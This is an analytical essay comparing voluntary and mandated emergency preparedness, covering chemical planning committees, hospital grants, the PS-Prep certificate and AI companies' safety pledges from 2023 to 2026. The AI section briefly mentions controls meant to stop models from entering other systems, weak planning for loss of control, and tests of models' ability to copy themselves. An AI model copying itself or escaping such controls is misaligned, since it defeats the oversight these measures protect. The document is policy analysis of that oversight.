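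A nuclear operator could lose its licence over a county's poor planning, so it had a strong reason to help pay for that planning. A chemical district might contain dozens of plants, and because none would have to close if the committee did nothing, each operator could reasonably hope that another would pay.

George Washington University surveyed the committees in the 1990s, and the Environmental Protection Agency did so in 2008. Most committees that replied were active, but the 1990s surveys also found a sizeable minority that did little or nothing. Uptake was therefore much wider than one might expect from a duty without funding or penalties, though well short of universal.

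Surveys of this kind tend to overstate how active the committees are, because an inactive committee may have nobody to fill in the form. If 40 out of 100 committees reply and 30 of those have held an exercise in the past year, the share holding exercises is 75 per cent among those that replied, but it could be as low as 30 per cent among all 100. A committee can also count an hour's discussion around a table as an exercise.

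Michael Lindell, an American disaster researcher, and his colleagues studied committees in Midwestern states to find out why some did better than others under the same law. The more effective committees tended to be better organised, with regular meetings and subcommittees that had definite tasks, and to have committed members and support from local officials and industry. A small budget for a part-time coordinator could help with the organisation, though it would not make officials care about the subject. It is uncertain whether good organisation made the committees more effective, because people who already take chemical accidents seriously are likely both to run good meetings and to write good plans.

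An explosion in West, Texas, showed that reporting a hazardous chemical does not ensure that responders are prepared for it. On 17 April 2013 a fire at a fertiliser depot in the town set off tons of ammonium nitrate, killing 15 people, 12 of whom were responding to the emergency. The company had reported the ammonium nitrate to state and local authorities, as the 1986 law required. But the chemical was not on the list of substances for which committees had to plan, and the volunteer firefighters had not trained for such an explosion. They approached the fire without knowing how dangerous it was.

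### What happens when a mandate ends

The depot in West had also failed to report its ammonium nitrate to a federal security programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. The programme began in 2007 and covered sites whose chemicals terrorists might steal or blow up. High-risk sites had to assess their weaknesses and adopt a security plan, which included training staff and preparing to respond to an attack. Federal inspectors checked the plans and could impose fines. Officials had not known that they should inspect the depot, which exploded six years into the programme.

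Congress let the programme's legal authority lapse on 28 July 2023, when it covered about 3,200 sites. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which ran the programme, could no longer require companies to report their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow their security plans. The sites already had plans and equipment, and the agency urged companies to continue voluntarily, offering free advice and visits.

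The lapse could have been a good test of whether companies stay prepared when the law no longer requires it, but it also stopped the inspections that would have provided the results. The agency could still visit sites that invited it, but a company that had abandoned its plan was unlikely to do so. Even while the programme was in force, the agency had found at least one security gap in more than a third of its inspections.

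Some measures would probably last longer than others. A fence or a camera costs little to keep once a company has paid for it, whereas drills and training cost money every year. Checks of staff against the government's list of suspected terrorists stopped because companies could not do them on their own. If many plants did keep up their drills, they might have done so because they expected Congress to restore the rules. A company that believed the lapse was permanent might have acted differently.

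## A voluntary certificate for businesses and paid preparedness for hospitals

After the September 11 attacks, the American government invited businesses to have their emergency plans certified at their own expense, but hardly any did. It also paid hospitals to prepare for mass casualties, and in 2016 it made preparedness a condition of their payment from public insurance.

### How certification worked

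The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that private companies were still largely unprepared. It endorsed a national preparedness standard and wanted courts, insurers and credit-rating agencies to consider whether a company met it. In August 2007 Congress told the Department of Homeland Security to create a voluntary certification programme, later called PS-Prep, and the department put FEMA in charge.

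FEMA's *Voluntary Private Sector Accreditation and Certification Preparedness Program* (2008) describes certification as "completely voluntary" and open to any company, hospital, university or stadium. It argues that incentives and certification often achieve preparedness faster than federal regulation does, because private organisations have more resources than the government and can move more quickly.

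According to Domestic Preparedness, a trade publication, the department received 25 proposed standards. It adopted three of them in June 2010.

| Standard | Who wrote it | Main concern | Price in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIS SPC.1 | ASIS International, an association of security professionals | Security, preparedness and continuity within one management system | Free |
| BS 25999 | British Standards Institution | Keeping essential activities going, or restarting them quickly | $19.99 for each of two parts |
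| NFPA 1600 | National Fire Protection Association | Emergency management and business continuity | Free |

All three require an organisation to exercise its plans as well as write them. The international standard ISO 22301 later replaced BS 25999.

The department left inspections to auditing firms. Under an agreement with the department, the ANSI-ASQ National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a non-governmental body, checked that these firms were competent and accredited them. A company then hired an accredited firm to compare its preparedness arrangements with a standard. Auditors would return periodically, and the department would publish the names of certified companies that wanted to be listed.

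This certificate is better evidence of preparedness than a written plan, but weaker evidence than a demanding exercise. The auditor checks that a company has a system for identifying risks, rehearsing its response and correcting faults, but the audit does not include a staged emergency to test whether the system works.

### More than four years to the first certificate

The law gave the department 210 days, until the end of February 2008, to start work on the programme. The department signed its agreement with ANAB that June, proposed the three standards in October 2009 and adopted them in June 2010. Domestic Preparedness reports that the work had slowed before the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of April 2010, after which the chairmen of two congressional committees pressed the department to hurry. ANAB began accepting applications from auditing firms in September 2010 (American National Standards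 Institute [ANSI], 2010). In March 2012, AT&T became the first company to receive a certificate.

Richard Cooper, a former Homeland Security official, called the delay an embarrassment in Defense Media Network's *PS-Prep Gives Us a Winner More Than Four Years Later*. He blamed Congress for providing no money, officials for fighting over who should run the programme, and the department's leaders for barely promoting it. In an earlier article for Security Debrief, he had called PS-Prep an unfunded mandate on the department itself. Marcus Pollock, who had worked on the programme, replied to the later article that officials had to consider hundreds of public comments on each proposal, but he conceded that there was little money.

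Slow administration explains why nobody obtained a certificate before 2011 or so, but not why so few companies wanted one afterwards. The number certified is uncertain, partly because companies could choose not to be listed. AT&T's *Disaster Ready* describes the company as the first in the private sector to be certified and the only communications company, so a few companies in other industries may also have been certified. But ANAB's *ASIS SPC.1 Security Preparedness* names only one auditing firm, National Quality Assurance USA, as recognised to use the PS-Prep mark. Probably very few of the roughly six million American businesses with employees were therefore certified.

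PS-Prep seems to have faded away without anyone formally ending it. FEMA's *About PS-Prep*, the agency's history of PS-Prep, was last updated in November 2016. The provision that created the programme remains in the U.S. Code, and ANAB still had a page offering accreditation in August 2026.

### Why companies did not apply

Some companies feared that a voluntary certificate would become compulsory. Cooper reported in 2009 that several in industry saw PS-Prep as indirect regulation and hoped it would disappear. Their fear was reasonable, because the 9/11 Commission had wanted the standard to define a company's legal duty of care. If courts had agreed, a company without a certificate might have been easier to sue.

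Other companies already had plans and saw no reason to pay an outsider to examine them. At a November 2010 Domestic Preparedness briefing, participants from a university and the Associated Press questioned whether PS-Prep should take priority over companies' existing plans. A company could also follow one of the standards, or obtain an ordinary ISO 22301 certificate, without joining PS-Prep. Low uptake of the PS-Prep certificate therefore doesn't show that companies were unprepared.

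Cost mattered most to small firms. Donald Byrne, a consultant who worked on PS-Prep, quotes a representative of the Insurance Institute for Business & Home Safety, a research body that insurers fund. The representative said that persuading small businesses was a real challenge because few would pay for certification without a tangible return. The institute offered them a free planning tool, but only a small fraction of American firms used it, so the auditor's fee was not the only obstacle.

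Many people also had not heard of the programme or did not understand it. Domestic Preparedness' *PS-Prep Is It Relevant?* describes a September 2010 survey of the publication's readers. Many opened the survey but very few answered, and most who did wanted to know more about PS-Prep. These readers worked in emergency preparedness, so ordinary managers probably knew even less.

The expected rewards were slow to arrive. *Being Prepared Makes Good Business Sense* (2012), a FEMA article published just after AT&T's certification, says that a culture of preparedness protects a company's investments. This gives companies a reason to prepare, but not to buy a certificate. FEMA could publicize a certified company but could not order insurers to lower its premiums.

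AT&T had less to change than most companies. It started its disaster recovery programme in 1991 and has spent more than $600m on it. Government Technology's *AT&T Becomes First Company to Receive DHS Disaster Certification* reports that the company had more than 320 equipment trailers and support vehicles for restoring communications. This is a clear case of self-selection, since the first company to volunteer had been preparing for 16 years before Congress created the programme.

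Ready Rating, a less demanding scheme, attracted more organisations. The American Red Cross developed it in St Louis with sponsorship from the brewer Anheuser-Busch, and Cooper wrote that hundreds of organisations had joined in less than four years. These were still a tiny share of American organisations. Members used a scoring tool to measure their own progress, which made joining easier but made membership weaker evidence of preparedness.

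Britain's experience with a voluntary cybersecurity certificate, Cyber Essentials, suggests that the problem went beyond PS-Prep's poor administration. Almost ten years after the certificate's launch, SC Media UK reported just under 35,500 registrations among 5.5 million businesses, or about 0.6 per cent. Most British businesses have no employees, so the share among employers was probably between 2 and 3 per cent. Almost half of the businesses that took the certificate dropped it after a year, although 67 per cent would recommend it. The government has required it for some public contracts since 2014, so not all of these registrations were voluntary.

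### How much ordinary businesses prepare

PS-Prep asked for far more than most American businesses had done. *Determinants of Business Disaster Preparedness in Two U.S. Metropolitan Areas* (Dahlhamer and D'Souza, 1997) analysed surveys of about 1,800 businesses around Memphis, Tennessee, and Des Moines, Iowa. Memphis is near an earthquake zone, and a flood in 1993 had left Des Moines without running water for more than a week. The surveys listed a dozen or more possible steps, such as storing first-aid supplies, writing a plan, holding drills and arranging to move to another building, and most businesses had taken only a few.

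Webb, Tierney and Dahlhamer (2000) found much the same in *Businesses and Disasters*, which summarises studies of about 5,000 firms in five areas. Firms preferred cheap and simple measures, and were more likely to have a first-aid kit than a generator or somewhere else to work.

Larger firms prepared more in both studies. A plan costs a small firm more in proportion to its size. If writing and rehearsing one costs $10,000, that is $1,000 per employee in a firm of ten but $10 in a firm of 1,000. A large firm may also have a safety manager to do this work, while a restaurant owner has to fit it in around running the restaurant.

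Firms that had been through a disaster also tended to prepare more, though the effect depends on what happened to them. An owner whose shop flooded has good reason to buy a generator, but one who saw other shops flood while their own stayed dry may conclude that it is safe.

The evidence on regulation is less direct. Financial firms were often better prepared than shops and restaurants, and regulators require banks to plan for interruptions. But banks also depend heavily on computers and lose money quickly when their systems fail, so many would plan without a rule. The surveys cannot separate the effect of regulation from the effect of this dependence.

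Unlike PS-Prep, the rules for American stockbrokers made continuity planning mandatory. In 2004, the year of the 9/11 Commission's report, the brokers' self-regulatory body required every member to have a written continuity plan and review it annually. The rule covered thousands of firms and gave them only a few months to comply. Many were small, and those could write simple plans.

When Hurricane Sandy approached New York in October 2012, the New York Stock Exchange had a plan to close its trading floor and continue electronically, and it first intended to do so. It instead shut completely for two days, partly because many firms had not tested that arrangement and feared mistakes, and partly out of concern for employees travelling in the storm.

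More preparation does not necessarily help a business recover. *Predicting Long-Term Business Recovery from Disaster* (Webb, Tierney and Dahlhamer, 2002) found no clear relationship between preparedness and recovery in firms studied several years after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew. Its measures of preparedness included first-aid supplies and other steps that protect people but do little to bring back customers. Firms that expect the worst damage may also prepare most, which would hide some of the benefit.

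### Advice from British councils

Since May 2006, Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has required local councils to advise businesses and voluntary organisations on how to keep operating during an emergency. The businesses themselves are encouraged to prepare but not required to, like building owners under California's notification-only programmes.

Councils published guides, ran workshops and sent businesses checklists. They had discretion over how much to do, so a council could meet the duty with a page on its website. They could charge for detailed help.

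The Chartered Management Institute, a professional body for managers, regularly surveyed its members about continuity plans. About half said their organisation had one in 2005, before the duty applied to councils. The share was still about half in 2010, then rose to around 60 per cent by 2012. The councils' advice is unlikely to explain the rise, which came four or five years after the advice began. By then, two severe winters had disrupted transport and many organisations were preparing for the London Olympics.

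The surveys do not prove that the advice was useless. Some businesses may have improved plans they already had, and without the advice, uptake might have fallen in the recession after 2008. The institute's members also tend to work for larger organisations, which are more likely to have plans. But if the duty had produced a large and rapid change, some sign of it should have appeared in the surveys between 2006 and 2010.

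### Paying hospitals to prepare

Hospitals have little commercial reason to prepare for mass casualties, because empty beds, spare ventilators and training days cost them money every year while most of the benefit goes to others. In 2002 the federal government began sharing the cost through what became the Hospital Preparedness Program.

The programme gives grants to states, territories and a few large cities, which pass money and equipment on to hospitals. Recipients bought protective suits, decontamination tents, radios and ventilators, and paid for training and exercises. From 2012 the programme put more emphasis on health care coalitions, which are local groups of hospitals, ambulance services and public health departments that plan together.

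Congress's annual funding rose quickly and then declined. These figures are approximate and exclude the emergency money for COVID-19.

| Financial year | Funding per year |
|---|---|
| 2002 | $135m |
| 2003–2004 | $515m |
| 2005 | $485m |
| 2006–2007 | $475m |
| 2008 | $425m |
| 2009 | $395m |
| 2010 | $425m |
| 2011–2012 | $380m |
| 2013 | $360m |
| 2014–2017 | $255m |
| 2018–2019 | $265m |
| 2020–2021 | $280m |
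| 2022 | $295m |
| 2023–2024 | $305m |

Adjusted for inflation, the programme's funding fell by nearly two-thirds between 2004 and 2024. The amount per hospital was also small. If all of the $255m available in 2014 had gone directly to about 5,000 hospitals, divided equally, each would have received about $50,000, less than the cost of employing one full-time coordinator.

Most hospitals already belonged to an accreditation scheme run by the Joint Commission, a private body that required emergency plans and regular drills. Accreditation is formally voluntary, but Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, accepts it as evidence that a hospital meets most of its conditions for participation. Hospitals therefore had a strong financial reason to comply before the first grant arrived.

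*Hospital Preparedness* (2003) reports the results of GAO's 2002 survey of more than 2,000 urban hospitals. About four in five respondents had a plan that covered bioterrorism, but fewer than half had held a drill for it. Half had fewer than six ventilators per 100 staffed beds. When the grants began, hospitals lacked equipment and practice much more often than plans.

The programme seems to have reduced these gaps. A 2009 evaluation by the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center's Center for Biosecurity, *Hospitals Rising to the Challenge*, concluded that individual hospitals had become significantly better prepared since the grants began, but that the country was not ready for a catastrophe. The evaluation relied largely on interviews with people involved in preparedness, who knew the subject well but had reason to value the programme. In 2011 the health department reported that 76 per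 cent of participating hospitals had met at least 90 per cent of its preparedness measures in 2009. Hospitals supplied much of that information themselves, and states depended on the grants.

Harder tasks took longer, such as writing rules for care when supplies run out. In 2008 GAO reviewed 20 states' plans for a sudden surge of patients and found that only seven had adopted or begun drafting such rules. A state can buy ventilators with a grant, but deciding who will go without one is politically difficult no matter how much money the state has.

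### A condition of payment

The health department published a rule in September 2016 that applied to 17 kinds of health care provider, including hospitals, nursing homes and dialysis centres. They had until 15 November 2017 to comply. To remain eligible for payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, each had to have four things:

- an emergency plan based on an assessment of the risks it faces
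- policies and procedures for carrying out the plan
- a plan for communicating with staff, patients and other organisations
- a programme of training and exercises

Hospitals initially had to hold two exercises a year, including a full-scale one with the local community where possible. A hospital that had to activate its plan in a real emergency could skip its next full-scale exercise. In 2019 the department relaxed the rule so that hospitals have to review their plans and train staff every two years instead of annually, but they still have to hold two exercises a year.

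A hospital that breaks the rule can lose its payments from the two programmes, which pay for more than two-fifths of American hospital care. Inspectors normally tell a hospital to correct its faults instead, because cutting off its payments could close it and harm the patients the rule is meant to protect. A penalty this drastic is hard to use, as was the threat to close the Indian Point reactor.

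The department estimated that the rule would cost providers about $373m in the first year and about $25m a year afterwards. It provided no new money, so the rule was an unfunded mandate like the duty of the chemical planning committees, but with a large potential penalty. Accredited hospitals had to change relatively little. The rule mattered more to smaller providers that had never faced such detailed requirements, many of which had received little or nothing from the grants.

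### Emergencies as a test

Hurricane Sandy struck 11 years after the attacks and before the federal rule. For *Hospital Emergency Preparedness and Response During Superstorm Sandy* (2014), the health department's inspector general surveyed 174 hospitals in the affected parts of New York, New Jersey and Connecticut. Of these, 89 per cent reported substantial difficulties, such as power failures and fuel shortages, but about 93 per cent kept their patients in place. NYU Langone in Manhattan had to evacuate more than 300 patients at night after floodwater disabled its backup power system.

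Before the storm, inspectors had criticised most of these hospitals for faults in their emergency arrangements, including some related to the problems that followed. The inspections did not ensure that hospitals corrected the faults in time. Some repairs, such as moving a generator system out of a basement, cost far more than a preparedness grant could cover.

In 2014, after 12 years of grants, 71 per cent of hospital administrators considered their hospital unprepared to receive a patient with Ebola. In 2017 the share was 14 per cent, according to the inspector general's *Hospitals Reported Improved Preparedness for Emerging Infectious Diseases After the Ebola Outbreak* (2018). By then, Congress had provided extra money for Ebola, the government had issued guidance and training, and administrators had seen an American hospital make widely publicised mistakes. Any of these could have caused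 the improvement, and the figures measure administrators' beliefs rather than their staff's performance.

COVID-19 tested the rule on a much larger scale, little more than two years after hospitals had to comply with it. In late March 2020 the inspector general interviewed administrators at 323 hospitals, who described severe shortages of diagnostic tests, protective equipment and staff. The rule required hospitals to plan for essential supplies but did not specify how much to keep, and many hospitals held only small stocks because storage was expensive.

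No ordinary hospital budget would have covered a pandemic of that size, so the shortages do not show that the grants or the rule failed. When hospitals around the world all wanted masks at once, even those with well-rehearsed purchasing plans could not get them. Cooperation between hospitals sometimes worked well. In Washington State, hospitals that had planned together for years set up a centre to spread patients among them, so that none filled up while others had empty beds. But the centre also depended on experienced staff and a major public hospital willing to run it.

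### Training and exercises

Evidence that training works is thin, even though governments often require it. *Effectiveness of Hospital Staff Mass-Casualty Incident Training Methods* (Hsu et al., 2004) reviewed 21 studies and found that drills helped staff learn procedures and exposed faults in communication and patient flow, but most studies were too weak to show how much the training improved a response. *The Effectiveness of Disaster Training for Health Care Workers* (Williams, Nocera and Casteel, 2008) also found the evidence insufficient. Researchers can rarely assign some hospitals to train and others not to, then wait for a disaster to compare their responses.

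Unannounced exercises can show how staff behave on an ordinary day, which the announced exercises near nuclear plants could not. Between December 2015 and May 2016, New York City sent actors pretending to have symptoms of measles or a dangerous respiratory infection into 49 emergency departments. Staff gave the supposed patient a mask and isolated them in 78 per cent of 95 drills. 39 per cent of the hospitals failed at least one drill, even though they knew the city was running the programme.

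The Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013 killed three people at the scene and injured more than 260, and everyone who reached a hospital alive survived. Boston's hospitals and ambulance crews had practised together for years, partly with federal money, and they quickly distributed the injured among several hospitals. The response is often cited as proof that exercises save lives, but Boston also had other advantages. Several major trauma centres were close by, medical teams were already at the finish line, and the bombs went off near a change of shift, when hospitals had extra staff. A less practised city with those advantages might have done nearly as well.

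Exercises can also identify a problem that nobody then solves. In the Crimson Contagion exercise, which ran from January to August 2019, the federal government, a dozen states and many hospitals rehearsed their response to an imaginary influenza pandemic. Participants found that the country did not have enough protective equipment and that agencies disagreed about who was in charge. COVID-19 arrived a few months later, which left little time to correct either problem, but the government had known about the shortage for years.

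### What can be separated

The hospital grants are stronger evidence that funding works than PS-Prep is that encouragement alone fails. PS-Prep had a poor launch, an obscure name and no clear reward, so its failure is little evidence of how a well-run campaign would do. The British duty and the low use of free planning tools suggest that even a well-run campaign would have had modest results among firms with no reason of their own to prepare.

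Most hospitals had plans before the grants began, probably because of accreditation. The grants probably account for much of the later improvement in equipment and exercises, since few hospitals would have bought decontamination tents without the money. The size of the grants' effect is unclear, because nearly every state took them and fear of terrorism was high everywhere. The effect of training can't be separated from the effect of money either, because the grants often paid for the training.

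The separate effect of the 2016 rule is even harder to estimate because the rule applied nationwide, most hospitals already met similar requirements, and the pandemic soon disrupted hospital operations. The best test would compare unaccredited hospitals, whose requirements changed more, with accredited hospitals nearby. If the unaccredited hospitals increased their exercises much more after 2017, and both groups received similar grants, the rule would be the most likely cause.

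## AI companies' safety pledges from 2023 to 2026

The leading AI companies have signed most of the safety pledges that governments have offered them, whereas hardly any American business applied for a preparedness certificate. The three main rounds of pledges were with the Biden White House in 2023, at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and with the Trump White House on 29 September 2026. Signing requires little of a company, so a better measure of uptake is how many companies took the steps they promised.

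### What the companies promised

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the first set of commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) lists eight commitments, which the companies said they would follow until regulations covering the same issues took effect.

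Five of the eight pledges had little to do with preparing for an incident. They covered testing models before release, labelling AI-generated sound and images, publishing reports on what models can do, researching risks to society, and using AI for problems such as climate change. In the three more relevant pledges, the companies promised to share information about dangers with governments and one another, to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

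Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to specify how the company would assess severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and what it would do if a model reached that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below that level.

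A company that decides on its response before it is under pressure is closer to being prepared. But the usual trigger is a worrying test result, and a company also needs to know what to do once a model has caused trouble. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) matches such frameworks to the first two phases of China's emergency system, prevention and monitoring; the remaining phases are response and recovery. The paper compares its own focus to fire-resistant building codes, which stop fires from starting, rather than to fire escapes.

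Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the 2026 accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies had joined the two earlier rounds. The one-page document asks for four layers of oversight:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and stop them from entering other computer systems unintentionally
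- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure somebody fixes any faults
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reviewers' reports

The three rounds cover the elements of preparedness unevenly.

| Element | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses | Risk assessments throughout a model's life | Monitoring of models during training and use |
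| Containment | None | Steps to take if a model crosses a risk threshold | Controls against unintended access to other systems |
| Reporting | Sharing information on dangers with governments and other companies | Fuller information for governments and other trusted bodies | Reports to a committee of the board |
| Exercises | None | None | None |
| Recovery | None | None | None |

A company could therefore keep every promise in all three rounds without ever holding a drill.

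### Scoring the 2023 commitments

The White House created no system for checking whether companies kept their 2023 promises. On the first anniversary, MIT Technology Review asked the original seven companies what they had done, and six replied. Wang and colleagues later assessed all 16 companies much more thoroughly.

They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They searched each company's publications up to 31 December 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator if they found enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

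OpenAI scored highest, with 25 points out of 30 (83.3 per cent). Apple scored lowest, with 13.3 per cent, though it had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The average was 53 per cent.

Even that average is somewhat inflated. Companies scored 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those with no models that generate sound or images received the points automatically. If that commitment were excluded, the average would fall to about 47 per cent.

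Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each satisfying two of the three indicators. Most companies, including Meta and Nvidia, satisfied none. The study gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another because it scores Palantir at zero in the text and 100 per cent in the table. Palantir mostly builds software around other companies' models, so the error hardly affects the results for frontier developers.

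Companies also did badly on encouraging outsiders to report weaknesses, averaging 34 per cent, and half of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues found this surprising, because a company that offers rewards for finding flaws has good reason to advertise those rewards. Salesforce, for example, had a reward programme but did not say that it covered AI systems, so it received no point. Earlier research had found that outside researchers were unsure whether companies would take legal action against them for testing models, a worry that may stop them from reporting a dangerous flaw.

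These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company may guard its model weights well but say little about how, since details could help a thief. The researchers also relied on companies' own statements, so a company could earn a point for a programme that worked badly. They gave credit for good steps even when a company's other conduct undermined the same goal. Meta, for example, received a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

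The study also cannot show that the commitments changed anything, because it has no scores from before July 2023 or for companies that did not sign. All 16 companies published information on what their models could do, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway.

Self-selection probably explains some of the differences in scores. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, averaged 74 per cent and the others 41 per cent. The Forum may have helped its members improve, but they were also among the largest companies and had the most staff for such work.

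None of the 30 indicators measures whether a company has a plan for a serious incident, because the commitments did not mention one. The closest indicator is probably the one on sharing non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic satisfied it, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. The other 14 companies had disclosed no comparable arrangement, though they may have had private contacts with officials.

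### How many Seoul signatories published a framework

The main Seoul promise is easier to check because anyone can look for a published framework. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, had identified frameworks from 12 companies, all among the 20 signatories. The eight signatories without one included the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Other counts may differ slightly because some companies have published general AI principles that set no thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

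Sixty per cent uptake is high for a voluntary scheme. The signatories were few and well known, and they had a fixed deadline, when governments would meet again. Later frameworks will be poorer evidence of how strong voluntary promises are, because California has required large frontier developers by law to publish one since January 2026.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Companies generally did not quantify how much risk they would tolerate or specify which capabilities would make them pause development. A company that adopted the best practices already present in the other frameworks would have scored only 52 per cent.

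Low grades may be partly due to demanding criteria, since AI companies lack the long accident records of older industries. But a company can name the capability at which it would stop without knowing the exact probability of a disaster.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades companies more broadly. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade of the eight companies, a C+. No company received better than a D on planning for the most extreme risks, including loss of control. The institute's strong view on how dangerous AI is may make its graders stricter, but the low marks agree with those of Stelling and colleagues.

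Both assessments rate safety plans in general. They are based on what companies have published or told the assessors. The assessors did not watch any company try to contain a simulated incident in an exercise like those held at nuclear plants.

Chinese companies have made separate promises, one of which deals more directly with response. Zhang and colleagues report that 17 companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of safety commitments in December 2024. They promised to test their models, set up ways of managing security weaknesses, and correct those weaknesses promptly. Five other companies joined when an industry body updated the commitments in July 2025. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results.

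### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. Commercially, this was among the riskiest promises any developer had made, because a long pause could let competitors overtake Anthropic.

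The policy did affect Anthropic's actions. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger filters to block help with weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. But these measures allowed the release to go ahead, and they burdened the company much less than a pause would have.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version separates the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Anthropic also promises to publish nonbinding safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

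Anthropic's main argument was that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone. The company also said that the science of testing was less clear than it had hoped, so it was often hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. It added that some of the strongest security measures would need help from governments, which had shown little interest in regulation.

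The first argument resembles Kunreuther and Heal's model, in which each firm protects itself only if the others do. If Anthropic is in that situation, a rule that applied to every developer might solve the problem, but urging Anthropic to keep the promise on its own would not.

The argument is also convenient for the company making it. Any developer can say that a rival would take its place, and outsiders cannot easily check how large a lead a company has or whether it would have used a pause well. Uncertainty about test results could equally be a reason for more caution. In Seoul, Anthropic had promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Companies set their own thresholds, so the new policy may still satisfy that promise, but that would mean the promise was weaker than it sounded.

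Anthropic did at least announce and explain the change, which made it easier to criticise than if it had quietly ignored its policy. But the episode shows that a company may not keep a voluntary commitment when doing so becomes expensive, which is also when the public would most want the company to keep it.

### Whether anyone can enforce the 2026 accord

Seven months later, the American government chose another set of voluntary promises. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will keep a self-regulatory approach to the major developers. President Trump called the commitments "morally binding." The accord is not legally enforceable, but it leaves open the possibility that its measures will later become law.

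The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the best case for this approach. It argues that voluntary rules can change as quickly as the technology, and that companies can choose a skilled auditor without waiting for the government to license one. An auditor may also find a faulty process before it causes harm. If something goes wrong, the auditor's records would help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest accident.

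Cato also thinks that the promises have some legal force because the companies made them in public. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a developer falsely advertises that an outside auditor checks its models, the FTC could accuse it of deception under existing law.

This kind of enforcement has worked before, though slowly. In 2012 the FTC settled a case accusing Facebook of misleading users about their privacy. The settlement included an order on the company's future conduct, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5bn for breaking it. The FTC can seldom fine a company for a first deception, so the large penalty came only after a second failure, and waiting for a second failure could be too late to prevent a catastrophic AI incident.

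The FTC would also need a clear promise to enforce. The accord calls for "robust" controls, and Cato itself asks which agency or document would decide whether a company's controls qualify. The FTC would normally have to show that a false statement mattered to consumers, which is easier for a claim about privacy than for one about the independence of a board committee. A company can also avoid the charge by openly withdrawing its promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, because consumer protection law by itself can only require a company to be truthful about its preparations.

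*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the FTC and the director of national intelligence jointly head the White House group that oversees AI. The chairman therefore knows the accord well and has the means to enforce it. But an official who has negotiated with the companies and wants the accord to look successful may hesitate to take one of them to court.

Those who consider pledges a poor substitute for law point to the companies that never signed. A new developer could also ignore the accord. Cato accepts this weakness and suggests that courts might eventually treat the accord as the standard of care for the whole industry, though that would take years of litigation. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China instead make safety frameworks and tests for catastrophic risks compulsory. Wang and colleagues add that a public pledge can make a company appear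 to be acting when it has changed nothing. The public may then see less need for a law.

The quality of the auditors is also in doubt. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document provides no common auditor or testing method. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to choose a lenient one, and two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), the chief executive of an auditing firm, calls the question of who audits the auditors a giant loophole. Her firm sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but her criticism could still be right.

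The accord's auditors lack both the uniform standards that INPO applied to every nuclear plant and the powerful regulator that stood behind it. Their reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four measures includes a promise to publish them.

Cato also worries that the accord leaves the government too much freedom. The accord does not specify what penalties officials may impose, or whether a good audit protects a company from legal action. An administration could use vague promises to punish a developer it disliked while overlooking the same fault at another. A law with defined duties and penalties would reduce both this danger and that of too little enforcement, although legislators might write it badly or take years to agree on it.

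### What has happened since October

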